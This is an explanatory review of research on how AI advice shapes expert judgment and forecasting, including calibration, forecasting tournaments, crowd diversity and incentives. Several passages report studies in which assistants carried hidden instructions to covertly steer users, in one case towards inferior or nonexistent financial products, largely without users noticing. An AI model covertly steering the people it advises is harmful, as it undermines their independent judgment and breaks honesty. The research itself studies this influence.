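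Even a perfectly calibrated AI can be badly overconfident in cases that an expert can recognise. Suppose an AI displays 90% confidence for each of 100 slides and is right on 90 of them. Ten of the slides are poorly stained, and the AI is right on only 4 of those, compared with 86 of the other 90. A pathologist who notices the poor staining should be 40% sure of the AI's answer, even though the AI displays 90%.

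## Whether experts know that AI influenced them

Researchers usually identify overreliance by comparing an expert's answer with the correct one, but many professional decisions have no correct answer. An analyst can measure a farm's productivity as harvest per hectare or as harvest per dollar of costs, and both are reasonable. If an AI agent persuades the analyst to use costs, the choice isn't a mistake, but it may reverse the conclusion. The analyst may not realise that they would have used hectares if the agent had argued for hectares.

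According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that when experts hand work to an agent, the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert still makes the important decisions, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*.

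### An agent with randomly assigned opinions

The trial had 50 participants who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of programmes or treatments. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the members had joined the service. The cooperative's board wanted to expand the service only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but did not say how to measure productivity.

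The analysts had to make four decisions about methods, each with two defensible options, and then recommend what to do with the service. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to make the strongest honest case for that option, without inventing data or hiding unfavourable results, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

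This design needs neither a correct answer nor a first estimate from the analyst. If the agent has no influence, analysts will choose its favoured option about half the time. The table combines the options listed in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) with the results reported by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
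| Weight of each farm | Equal, or by production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

Overall, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. ifeng ran a headline saying that AI controlled 86% of top experts' key decisions, which overstates the result because some of those choices would have been the same anyway. Analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative, which is a better measure of the agent's influence. The two figures are consistent. If the agent determined 72% of the choices and the other 28% would have been the same whichever option it favoured, half of that 28% would match the agent's option by chance, and 72 + 14 = 86.

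### How a choice of method decides a recommendation

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. According to ifeng, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the service when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36% when it opposed it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). Analysts also seemed more willing to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but this 23-point effect was not significant either (*p* = 0.110). With only 50 analysts, the trial could easily miss a fairly large effect.

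The agent may have had less direct influence here because the analysts already had an estimate, and the board's threshold then left them little to decide. But the estimate depended on the earlier choices, each of which could move it by several percentage points.

A simplified example shows how. Suppose the service raises crop yield per hectare by 5% on small farms and 1% on large ones, and raises operating costs by 2% on both. Small farms are 80% of the members but grow only 40% of the crop. The estimated gain in productivity then depends on two of the four decisions:

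| | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production |
|---|---|---|
| Crop yield per hectare | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Yield per operating cost | 2.2% | 0.6% |

Only one of the four combinations passes a threshold of 3%. The figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 4.2% is the average improvement per farm, while the 2.6% is the increase in the cooperative's total harvest. An analyst who accepts the agent's advice on both decisions has largely settled what to recommend, even if the agent never suggests a final recommendation.

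The trial's results fit this explanation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used the agent's assigned opinions on the four methods to predict whether analysts would recommend expanding or discontinuing the service. These predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

An agent can also change a conclusion without changing the estimate, so an expert who checks only the estimates would not notice. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers instructed coding agents to favour a hypothesis. The agents' estimates hardly moved, but one agent almost always concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis. In 5 of 20 runs, up from 1 of 20, another agent counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two results was statistically significant. If each result has a 5% chance of reaching significance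 by luck and the two are independent, this rule raises the chance of false support to almost 10%.

### Persuaded, indifferent or saving effort

The agent's opinions were random, so they must have caused most of the analysts' agreement with them. It is less clear why the analysts followed them.

The analysts may have found the agent's reasons convincing. That would be sensible if they assumed that the agent would also mention any good reasons for the other option. But it rarely explained why a competent expert might choose differently, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), and the analysts didn't know that it would have argued just as strongly for the other option.

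The analysts may also have been indifferent. If both options are defensible, an analyst loses little by accepting either. KIberblick reports that analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions. In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst took a position, and the researchers think many analysts had no opinion yet.

But indifference can't easily explain what happened when analysts did have an opinion. In 38 cases, they stated a preference before the agent did. They changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed, but only 6% of the time when it agreed. A coin flip decided whether the agent disagreed, so if analysts were simply changing their minds on reflection, they would have done so about equally often either way. With so few cases, the true difference could be considerably smaller or larger, but it is very unlikely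 to be zero.

According to ifeng, one analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent argued for a different option on two of the decisions, and the analyst told it to use what it had recommended. We can't tell from the reply whether the analyst was persuaded or just wanted to finish.

The analysts may therefore also have agreed to save effort. They could have asked the agent for the other option in one sentence, so agreeing saved little coding, but it may have saved them from thinking the choice through. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) found signs of a trade-off between finishing work and checking it among 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often left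 the test unfinished so that they could check the agent's work. This shows that professionals can save effort by checking less, but not that the analysts in Anthropic's trial did so.

The trial can't show whether analysts followed the agent because it persuaded them, because doing so saved effort, or because their own preference was weak. Researchers could test whether the agent's arguments mattered by having it give some analysts its preference without reasons. If those analysts followed it just as often, the arguments probably mattered little.

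Under any of these explanations, the analyst might not notice the influence. A persuaded analyst may remember that the argument came from the agent, or may later think it was their own. To find out which happened, researchers have to look at what the analysts reported.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the agent's opinions had been assigned.

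ifeng quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind calling this a classic case of subconscious manipulation. The evidence doesn't go that far. The analysts had to say why an option was better, which is a different question from who suggested it. An engineer who explains the choice of a steel beam will usually talk about the load, even if a colleague recommended the beam. Leaving out the agent is therefore not the same as denying its influence, and repeating its arguments is what we would expect from someone who found them convincing.

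The ownership ratings are also hard to interpret. They concerned the recommendation, where the agent's direct effect was weakest. An analyst who compared the estimate with the board's threshold had some reason to call the result their own, but would have overlooked the agent's influence on the estimate. Only about half of the analysts gave this rating, so many of them credited the agent with at least an equal share.

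Analysts who deferred to the agent were about as confident as those who did not. ifeng reports an average confidence of 71 for analysts who followed the agent on all four methods and 73 for those who departed from it at least once, on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (staking one's professional reputation). The agent had steered the first group only towards defensible options, so their score doesn't mean that they were overconfident.

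People can also fail to notice an AI that steers them towards a bad option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants, who rated options for financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI advisor. Two of the three advisors had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, such as a product that did not exist. In the financial decisions, these two advisors shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, yet 87% and 79% of participants called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral advisor. The lower ratings suggest that a minority noticed something wrong. But helpfulness ratings don't directly measure awareness, because someone can find an advisor helpful while knowing that it influenced them.

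### How far the trial's results apply

The 86% is not a general rate of deference. In Heil (2026), *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, the management scholar Nicolai Foss points out that hidden instructions deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences and that the decision had no real consequences. The study also used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. According to another ifeng (2026) report, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but 50 people are too few to rule out moderate differences.

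The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the best result. The effect on the four methods is so large that such a choice is unlikely to have produced it. The late registration matters more for weaker results, such as the 17-point effect on recommendations.

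Another 11 analysts worked without AI. Six of them made serious errors in their methods or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Their median time was also longer, at 90 minutes compared with 65. The difference in errors is too large to be due to chance, but according to ifeng these analysts had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed in skill or motivation. If the agent did cause the difference, it reduced analysts' mistakes on questions with a right answer, though it also made them somewhat less independent on questions without one.

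### Asking experts whether AI influenced them

Older research also gives reasons to doubt people's accounts of what influenced their judgments. According to The Transmitter, the estate agents who denied that asking prices had influenced them credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgment. People in the experiments on useless advice also seem to have moved their estimates further than they intended. The estate agents' denials are stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge than the analysts' silence about the AI, because the agents were answering a direct question about the price.

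Even a careful and honest expert may be unable to tell whether AI influenced them. To know whether the agent influenced their choice of yield per hectare, an analyst would have to know what they would have chosen if it had argued for operating costs, but they had only one of those conversations. Comparing analysts who heard opposite arguments can show whether the agent influenced the group, but not which analysts it influenced. An analyst whom the agent never influenced would still match all four coin flips one time in 16, so if it influenced none of the 50, about three would match all four by luck.

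Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why the choices in it fit the question and how the conclusions might change under alternatives. Being able to explain a choice is weak evidence of independent judgment, because most of the analysts could give reasons and many of those reasons came from the agent. Knowing what the alternatives would have shown is better evidence, because it takes work that was missing from the agent's one-sided case. A record of what the expert favoured before hearing from the agent would also help, but only if the expert had formed an opinion by then.

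Experts who agree may also be less independent than they think. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned opinions, it chose the same combination of options in 91% of 123 runs. Foss gives the example of three departments that recommend the same investment after using the same AI system. Each could honestly say it had made its own decision, although all three had started from the same assumptions.

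## Forecasters with language-model assistants

The choices in Anthropic's trial had no correct answers, so researchers couldn't tell whether the agent's influence made the analysts' conclusions more or less accurate. No person or AI can know the answer to a forecasting question in advance, but researchers can measure whether advice helped once the outcome is known.

### How forecasts are scored

For events that either happen or don't, the usual measure is the Brier score, here in its simplest form:

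$$\text{score} = (\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2$$

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an economist gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bank cuts rates and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. An answer of 50% always scores 0.25. As before, lower scores are better, but each score is half as large as in the version Logg and colleagues used.

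A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore average the scores over many questions. Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If the true chance of a rate cut is 70%, the economist can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by answering 70%. Exaggerating to 90% would worsen this to 0.25. Without squaring, the economist would score better by exaggerating, because the expected error would be 0.42 for an answer of 70% but only 0.30 for an answer of 100%.

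Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares two teams using the logarithm of the probability each gave to the outcome that occurred. On a yes-or-no question, if one team gave that outcome 70% and the other gave it 80%, the first team scores 100 × ln(0.7 / 0.8), or about −13, against the second.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The value of an AI assistant depends on how its forecasts compare with the user's own. In late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as teams of the best human forecasters.

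The most direct evidence comes from tournaments in which Metaculus gives the same questions to ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and to AI bots. It hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, then compares the Pros as a team with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's scores, where a negative score means that the Pros did better:

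| Season | Bot team's score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 is like giving a 65% chance to outcomes that the Pros gave 80%. The latest score is like giving them 79.8%, and its difference from zero could easily be due to chance. The best individual human forecasters still have a small lead. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

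ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

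This comparison is less direct than the Metaculus one. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between their questions and the newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

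Another objection is that forecasters on ForecastBench receive the market price with each question taken from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price. Superforecasters and AI systems may therefore score alike on these questions partly because both stay close to the price. An assistant that mostly repeats a market price is of little use to someone who can look it up.

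The top systems are also specialised products that search for news and combine several forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general chatbots about six months behind them. But most professionals aren't superforecasters either, and *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) notes that even subject-matter experts often forecast poorly in their own fields. For a typical expert, a strong AI forecast probably deserves well over half the weight.

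### A good assistant and a biased one

The best-known trial of forecasting with a language model took place when AI forecasts were much worse than they are now. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast six quantities for the end of that year (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). They excluded 161 participants who failed an attention check or didn't use their assistant, which left 991 for analysis. Participants received $5, and three of the most accurate won $100.

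One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to act like a superforecaster, for example by starting from how often similar events had happened. A second group used the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect such base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model, DaVinci-003, instructed not to make forecasts. Participants could not see which kind of assistant they had, and the GPT-4-Turbo assistants had no internet access.

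The researchers measured the distance between each forecast and the true figure, limited the influence of extreme answers, and divided by the spread of errors in the control group so they could average across questions. They also asked both GPT-4-Turbo assistants for direct forecasts. The last two columns show how far those forecasts were above or below the true figure.

| Question | Error, control | Error, good assistant | Error, biased assistant | Good assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast |
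|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights in a day | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| AI papers posted in a month | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Roubles per dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |
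| **Average** | **0.89** | **0.68** | **0.64** | | |

The good assistant reduced average error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. Surprisingly, the biased assistant's users did as well as the good assistant's users, even though the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions.

The question about Bitcoin's hash rate, the computing power of its network, explains much of this. The answer was in the hundreds of millions, but many participants seem to have entered something like the price of a bitcoin, which was around $40,000. The median forecast with the biased assistant was about 100,000 times higher than with the good one, which put it much closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. Both assistants beat the control with or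 without the question, but Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave it out only after seeing the results, so the ranking of the two assistants needs another test.

The biased assistant probably helped partly because its users knew so little. Someone who doesn't know how many commercial flights there are in a day could be wrong by a factor of ten, so a number that is 46% too high would still be a big improvement. The assistant's forecasts were also too high on all six questions, which helps when people's own guesses are too low. An expert who already knows the rough size of the answer would gain much less from it and could easily lose accuracy. Even in this study, people who used the biased assistant did worse than the control group on the rouble, where recent exchange rates were easy to find.

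Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model helped people think, separately from the forecasts it gave. The flights question fits this idea. Users of the biased assistant had smaller errors on that question than users of the good one, although the biased assistant's own forecast was much further from the truth. But the model's answers vary between conversations, so many users may have received better forecasts than the one the researchers got when they asked it directly.

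The trial didn't include people working without any AI. The control group used a weak model that could have distracted or misled them. If so, the figures of 24% and 28% overstate the benefit of assistance, though Schoenegger and colleagues think this unlikely. The control model was also less capable and had been told not to forecast, so we can't separate the value of a better model from the value of receiving a number. The researchers didn't score the assistants' own forecasts on the same scale, so we can't tell whether people improved on them.

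Better forecasters gained as much as others, but the measure of skill was crude. It was based on participants' answers to three short questions, such as whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would occur somewhere in the world within about six weeks, and their guesses about how others would answer.

### People and statistical models

Before language models, researchers tried giving forecasters help from statistical models. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, organised by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams built systems for predicting geopolitical events. One of them, SAGE, showed people forecasts from models that extend past trends, and combined human and machine forecasts. According to Schoenegger and colleagues, Benjamin and colleagues found in 2023 that SAGE was more accurate than a human-only baseline. Because this result is for the whole system, it doesn't show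 how much of the gain came from people using the models' forecasts well and how much from combining the forecasts afterwards.

Hybrid systems don't always do better. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran prediction markets on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. In the hybrid markets, held in 2023, researchers traded alongside software agents trained on 402 earlier replications. The agents used features such as a paper's statistics and where it was published, and did not use language models. Ninety-seven researchers took part.

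Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets mostly matched or beat markets with agents alone. The hybrid markets' average error was lower in four of the six fields and higher in marketing and education. But they measured accuracy by absolute error, which favors exaggerated forecasts. Giving every study a 100% chance of replicating would have produced an average error of 0.43, lower than that of both the hybrid markets (0.45) and the agents (0.47).

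The paper lists the final market prices, so the forecasts can also be compared by Brier score. The agents alone score 0.249 and the hybrid markets 0.246, about the same as answering 50% every time. The agents' prices all fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted that every study would replicate, but only 17 of the 30 did. For the 15 studies that also had a human-only market, the scores are 0.262 for agents, 0.258 for hybrids and 0.244 for people. The main lesson is that adding people to a model with almost no useful information won't produce good forecasts unless the people know more.

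Businesses that forecast demand have more data and quicker feedback. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a large retail field experiment by Revilla and colleagues, in which automated forecasts did best when demand was uncertain and the forecast covered a short period. Human adjustments improved accuracy for longer forecasts in stable conditions. People may have helped less when demand was uncertain because random swings can easily look like patterns to someone adjusting a forecast.

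They also describe a study by Fahse and Schmitt of a bakery that used AI to predict the next day's sales. Forecasts became more accurate and the bakery threw less away, but it also sold less. Error scores treat a forecast that is ten loaves too high the same as one that is ten too low, but turning customers away may cost the bakery more than having ten loaves left over. A manager may therefore have a good reason to raise the AI's forecast, even if that makes it less accurate.

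### When a forecaster can be sure of gaining

Forecasters often don't know how accurate a new AI model is on their questions. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a forecaster can still be certain that using the AI will help. In their method, the forecaster responds only to the part of the AI's forecast that the forecaster could not have predicted from their own forecast.

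Suppose a sales manager forecasts 40 units and knows that the AI usually forecasts 45 when they forecast 40. This time the AI forecasts 65, 20 more than expected. The manager adds a small fraction of that difference, such as a tenth, and settles on 42. Byun and Wilder prove that some fraction will reduce average squared error if the AI's forecasts contain at least a known minimum of information about the true value and the AI's errors are not positively correlated with the manager's.

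If the errors are positively correlated, a surprisingly high AI forecast may mean that both forecasts are too high, and moving toward it could make the manager's forecast worse. The guarantee then holds only if the AI is informative enough, and the manager's own forecasts noisy enough, to outweigh the shared error. A manager with good records of past errors can benefit from any new information the AI provides.

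Byun and Wilder found that GPT-5's errors had a correlation with human errors of 0.96 on ForecastBench questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. They tried several prompts meant to make the model's errors less like people's. Only one, which told the model to reason against the obvious view, produced a negative correlation, and only for the experiments. Combining the forecasts from that prompt with people's reduced squared error by about 6%.

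People's errors and GPT-5's can have a correlation of 0.96 without the two thinking almost identically. Suppose two forecasters who have never met both give an event a chance of about 60%. If it happens, both are about 0.4 too low, and if it doesn't, both are about 0.6 too high. Their errors will be highly correlated because neither could foresee the outcome. The outcomes in the experiments were measured effects instead of yes-or-no events, which may be why the correlation there was much lower. The ForecastBench sample is also unusual because the average squared errors were 0.51 for people and 0.45 for GPT-5, about twice the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give.

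### When everyone consults the same model

Organisations often average several people's forecasts because their errors partly cancel. If everyone consults the same AI, its error enters every forecast and doesn't cancel.

Suppose ten people forecast a company's sales, each with a typical error of 10, and their errors are independent. The average of their forecasts has a typical error of 10 / √10, or about 3.2. Now everyone sees a forecast from an AI with a typical error of 5, independent of theirs, and gives it a weight of *w*. The typical error of the group's average becomes

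$$\sqrt{(1-w)^2 \cdot \frac{10^2}{10} + w^2 \cdot 5^2}$$

| Weight on the AI | Error of one forecaster | Correlation between forecasters' errors | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 0.04 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1 | 5.0 |

Each person does best with a weight of 0.8 on the AI's estimate, but if all ten use that weight, the group does worse than it would without the AI. The group does best when everyone uses a weight of about 0.3, which is far too low for someone forecasting alone. The usual tendency to give advice too little weight could therefore help a group while making each member less accurate.

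The danger is smaller if the forecasters already make similar mistakes, for instance from reading the same news. If their own errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten forecasts has a typical error of 6.1 without the AI and 4.2 when everyone gives the AI a weight of 0.8. An AI could also make a group's information more diverse. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's decisions were more correlated with one another than with a machine's.

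Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing the median forecasts of their three groups. With all six questions, the average error of the medians was 0.55 for the control group, 0.52 with the good assistant and 0.41 with the biased one. Without the hash rate question, the errors were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28. On those five questions, the biased assistant made individuals more accurate but nearly doubled the error of their median. We would expect this if people's own errors were large but fell on both sides of the truth, and the assistant pushed all their forecasts in the same direction. Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because the result depends heavily on one question.

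According to Chakravorti and colleagues, Fügener and colleagues showed in 2021 that AI advice can make individuals more accurate while harming the wisdom of the crowd.

Using several copies of a model probably won't restore the lost diversity. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three language models forecast 202 events, read each other's reasoning and then revise their forecasts. Groups of three different models improved by about 4%, although this was statistically significant only when all three had the same background information. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. Colleagues who each ask the same chatbot may likewise get differently worded answers with little new information.

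Adding more models doesn't always help, because weak ones can make the average forecast worse. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the ten best scored −0.26.

### Whether a person still improves a strong AI forecast

Human forecasts can still contain information that a good AI lacks. Alur and colleagues tested their AI system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, where prices reflect the bets of many traders. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than either alone. The traders' judgment therefore improved the AI's forecasts, at least for a 2025 system.

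The Metaculus results suggest that people could still improve on the bots' forecasts in 2026. According to Metaculus, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of questions in the spring tournament, but the bots often won by more when they won. The two teams were therefore about equally accurate overall, but they disagreed on many questions. Averaging forecasts helps when that happens. If one team forecasts 90% and the other 50%, their average of 70% has a Brier score 0.04 better than the mean of their two scores, whether or not the event happens.

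That benefit comes from combining two separate forecasts, so it doesn't show that a person who edits the AI's forecast will improve it. The Pros may already be assisted forecasters, because *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, notes that Pros use language models. If many of them did so in the tournaments, highly skilled people with AI help have only tied with AI working alone, although the best few still beat every individual bot.

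Even this advantage may not last. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where people could improve a computer's play from about 1994 to 2004 but have been much weaker than computers since. Unlike chess players, though, forecasters may have relevant information that the computer lacks. A sales manager who knows that a large customer is about to leave can correct even an excellent AI without access to that fact. A manager who has only read the same news as the AI will usually do better to accept its forecast, unless they have a record of beating it.

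## Stakes, incentives and accountability

Most people in advice experiments have little to lose. By contrast, a pathologist's estimate may determine a patient's treatment, and the pathologist may have to defend it to colleagues. If people use advice better when more depends on it, laboratory results will exaggerate how badly experts use AI at work.

"Stakes" can mean payment for accuracy, the importance of the outcome to other people, or having to answer to someone for the decision (accountability). These often occur together but could affect the use of advice differently. A bonus for accuracy gives a pathologist a reason to study the slide longer. It favours neither the AI's estimate nor the pathologist's own, so it could raise or lower the weight on the AI's. Concern for the patient might make the pathologist check the AI's work, or order another test without changing the estimate. Having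 to answer to a head of department who trusts the AI could increase the weight on its estimate without any extra checking.

### Very large payments and anchoring

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether large payments reduce anchoring and other well-known errors. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford bonuses that were large relative to students' incomes. Some students could earn 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer, and others could earn 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income.

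In the anchoring task, each student's anchor was either the first two digits of their birth year or 100 minus that number, depending on the last digit of their phone number. This made the anchor about 20 or about 80, and students could see that it was arbitrary. They said whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below the anchor. They then gave an estimate between 0 and 100, and could earn the bonus if it was within two of the right answer.

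With the smaller bonus, estimates rose by 0.49 for each extra point in the anchor, so students with a high anchor answered about 30 points higher than those with a low one. With the bonus 100 times as large, estimates rose by 0.51 per point, even though students tried harder and spent about a quarter more time on each question. Given the statistical uncertainty, the large bonus could have reduced the anchor's effect to about 0.35, but not close to zero.

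Performance improved significantly on only one of six tasks, a set of trick questions called the Cognitive Reflection Test, where correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. In one question, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10, but anyone who checks will find that the total would be 120. A student who doesn't know how far away Jupiter is can't check an estimate this way. A blind guess had about a one in 20 chance of being close enough for the bonus, and thinking longer would not have improved that chance much.

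Based on this result, Enke and colleagues reject the suggestion by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues that people stop adjusting from an anchor because more thought isn't worth the effort. A month's income should have made it worthwhile. Experts might still benefit more from the extra time than these students did, because they have relevant knowledge.

### Payment and the weight on AI advice

Older experiments suggested that financial incentives could make people use algorithms less. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, reports that Arkes and colleagues in 1986 and Ashton in 1990 found that incentives seemed to make people put unproductive effort into their own judgments instead of relying on the algorithm.

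The same team found the opposite in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2024). Almost 1,500 people estimated the prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna, and about two thirds of them saw an algorithm's estimate after giving their own. Participants received either a fixed payment or one based on their own performance or their rank against others. When the researchers described the advice simply as coming from an AI, performance pay raised the average weight on it by 0.14 for the first apartment and by about 0.09 for the others. Pay based on rank had a smaller effect.

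Participants were right to give the algorithm's estimate more weight. In a regression predicting the true price, the algorithm's estimate had a weight of 0.85 and the participant's own first estimate only 0.05, so participants would have done best to adopt the algorithm's estimate almost completely. But payment mostly did not make their final estimates significantly more accurate. The increase in weight was small, and first estimates and use of advice varied so much between participants that a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

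Performance pay also seems to have made people less sensitive to how the researchers described the algorithm. Participants with fixed pay gave its advice more weight if they read that it also incorporated human expertise, but this description made little difference to those with performance pay.

In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, where the AI was almost always wrong, payments and penalties made people ask for its answer less often. Payment might make people more selective, since it increased reliance on a good algorithm in one study and reduced reliance on a bad one in the other. However, the tasks were very different, and neither study mixed good and bad advice enough to show whether the same person could tell one from the other.

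Shaw and Nave provide a better test in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test and could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than without the assistant when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The third experiment added payments and feedback for each question. Accurate AI increased the gains from these incentives, but wrong AI still reduced accuracy.

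This is stronger evidence that payment may not protect people from bad advice than the Jupiter question result, because participants could have checked many of the answers themselves and payment had improved performance on this kind of question in Nairobi. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, and incentives may have reduced the harm without eliminating it.

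Paying for advice is different from being paid for accuracy. Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal (2004) and Gino (2008) found that judges who paid for advice tended to give it more weight. In Gino's experiments, they did so even though free advice was just as good. Price can be a reasonable sign of quality when people know nothing else about an advisor, but a high price doesn't make a hospital's AI more accurate. These older laboratory findings are about human advice and need replication with AI.

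### When more effort improves decisions

Payment can change how much people use advice without making them better at choosing when to use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. An expert who rejects its answer chooses the opposite one, which is correct only if the AI was wrong. The table compares four ways of using this AI.

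| How the expert responds | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| Rejects a few answers at random | 10% | 10% | 74 |
| Rejects more answers at random | 30% | 30% | 62 |
| Rejects mostly wrong answers | 60% | 10% | 84 |

If a bonus makes an expert more suspicious but no better at recognising errors, the expert could move from the second row to the third and get 12 more cases wrong. This AI gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so an expert will do better than always following it only if they are more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

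General suspicion does help when an AI is usually wrong. If it were right in only 20 of the 100 cases, rejecting 30% of its answers at random would raise the number of correct decisions from 20 to 38. The payments in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues could therefore have improved accuracy just by making people warier of the AI in general.

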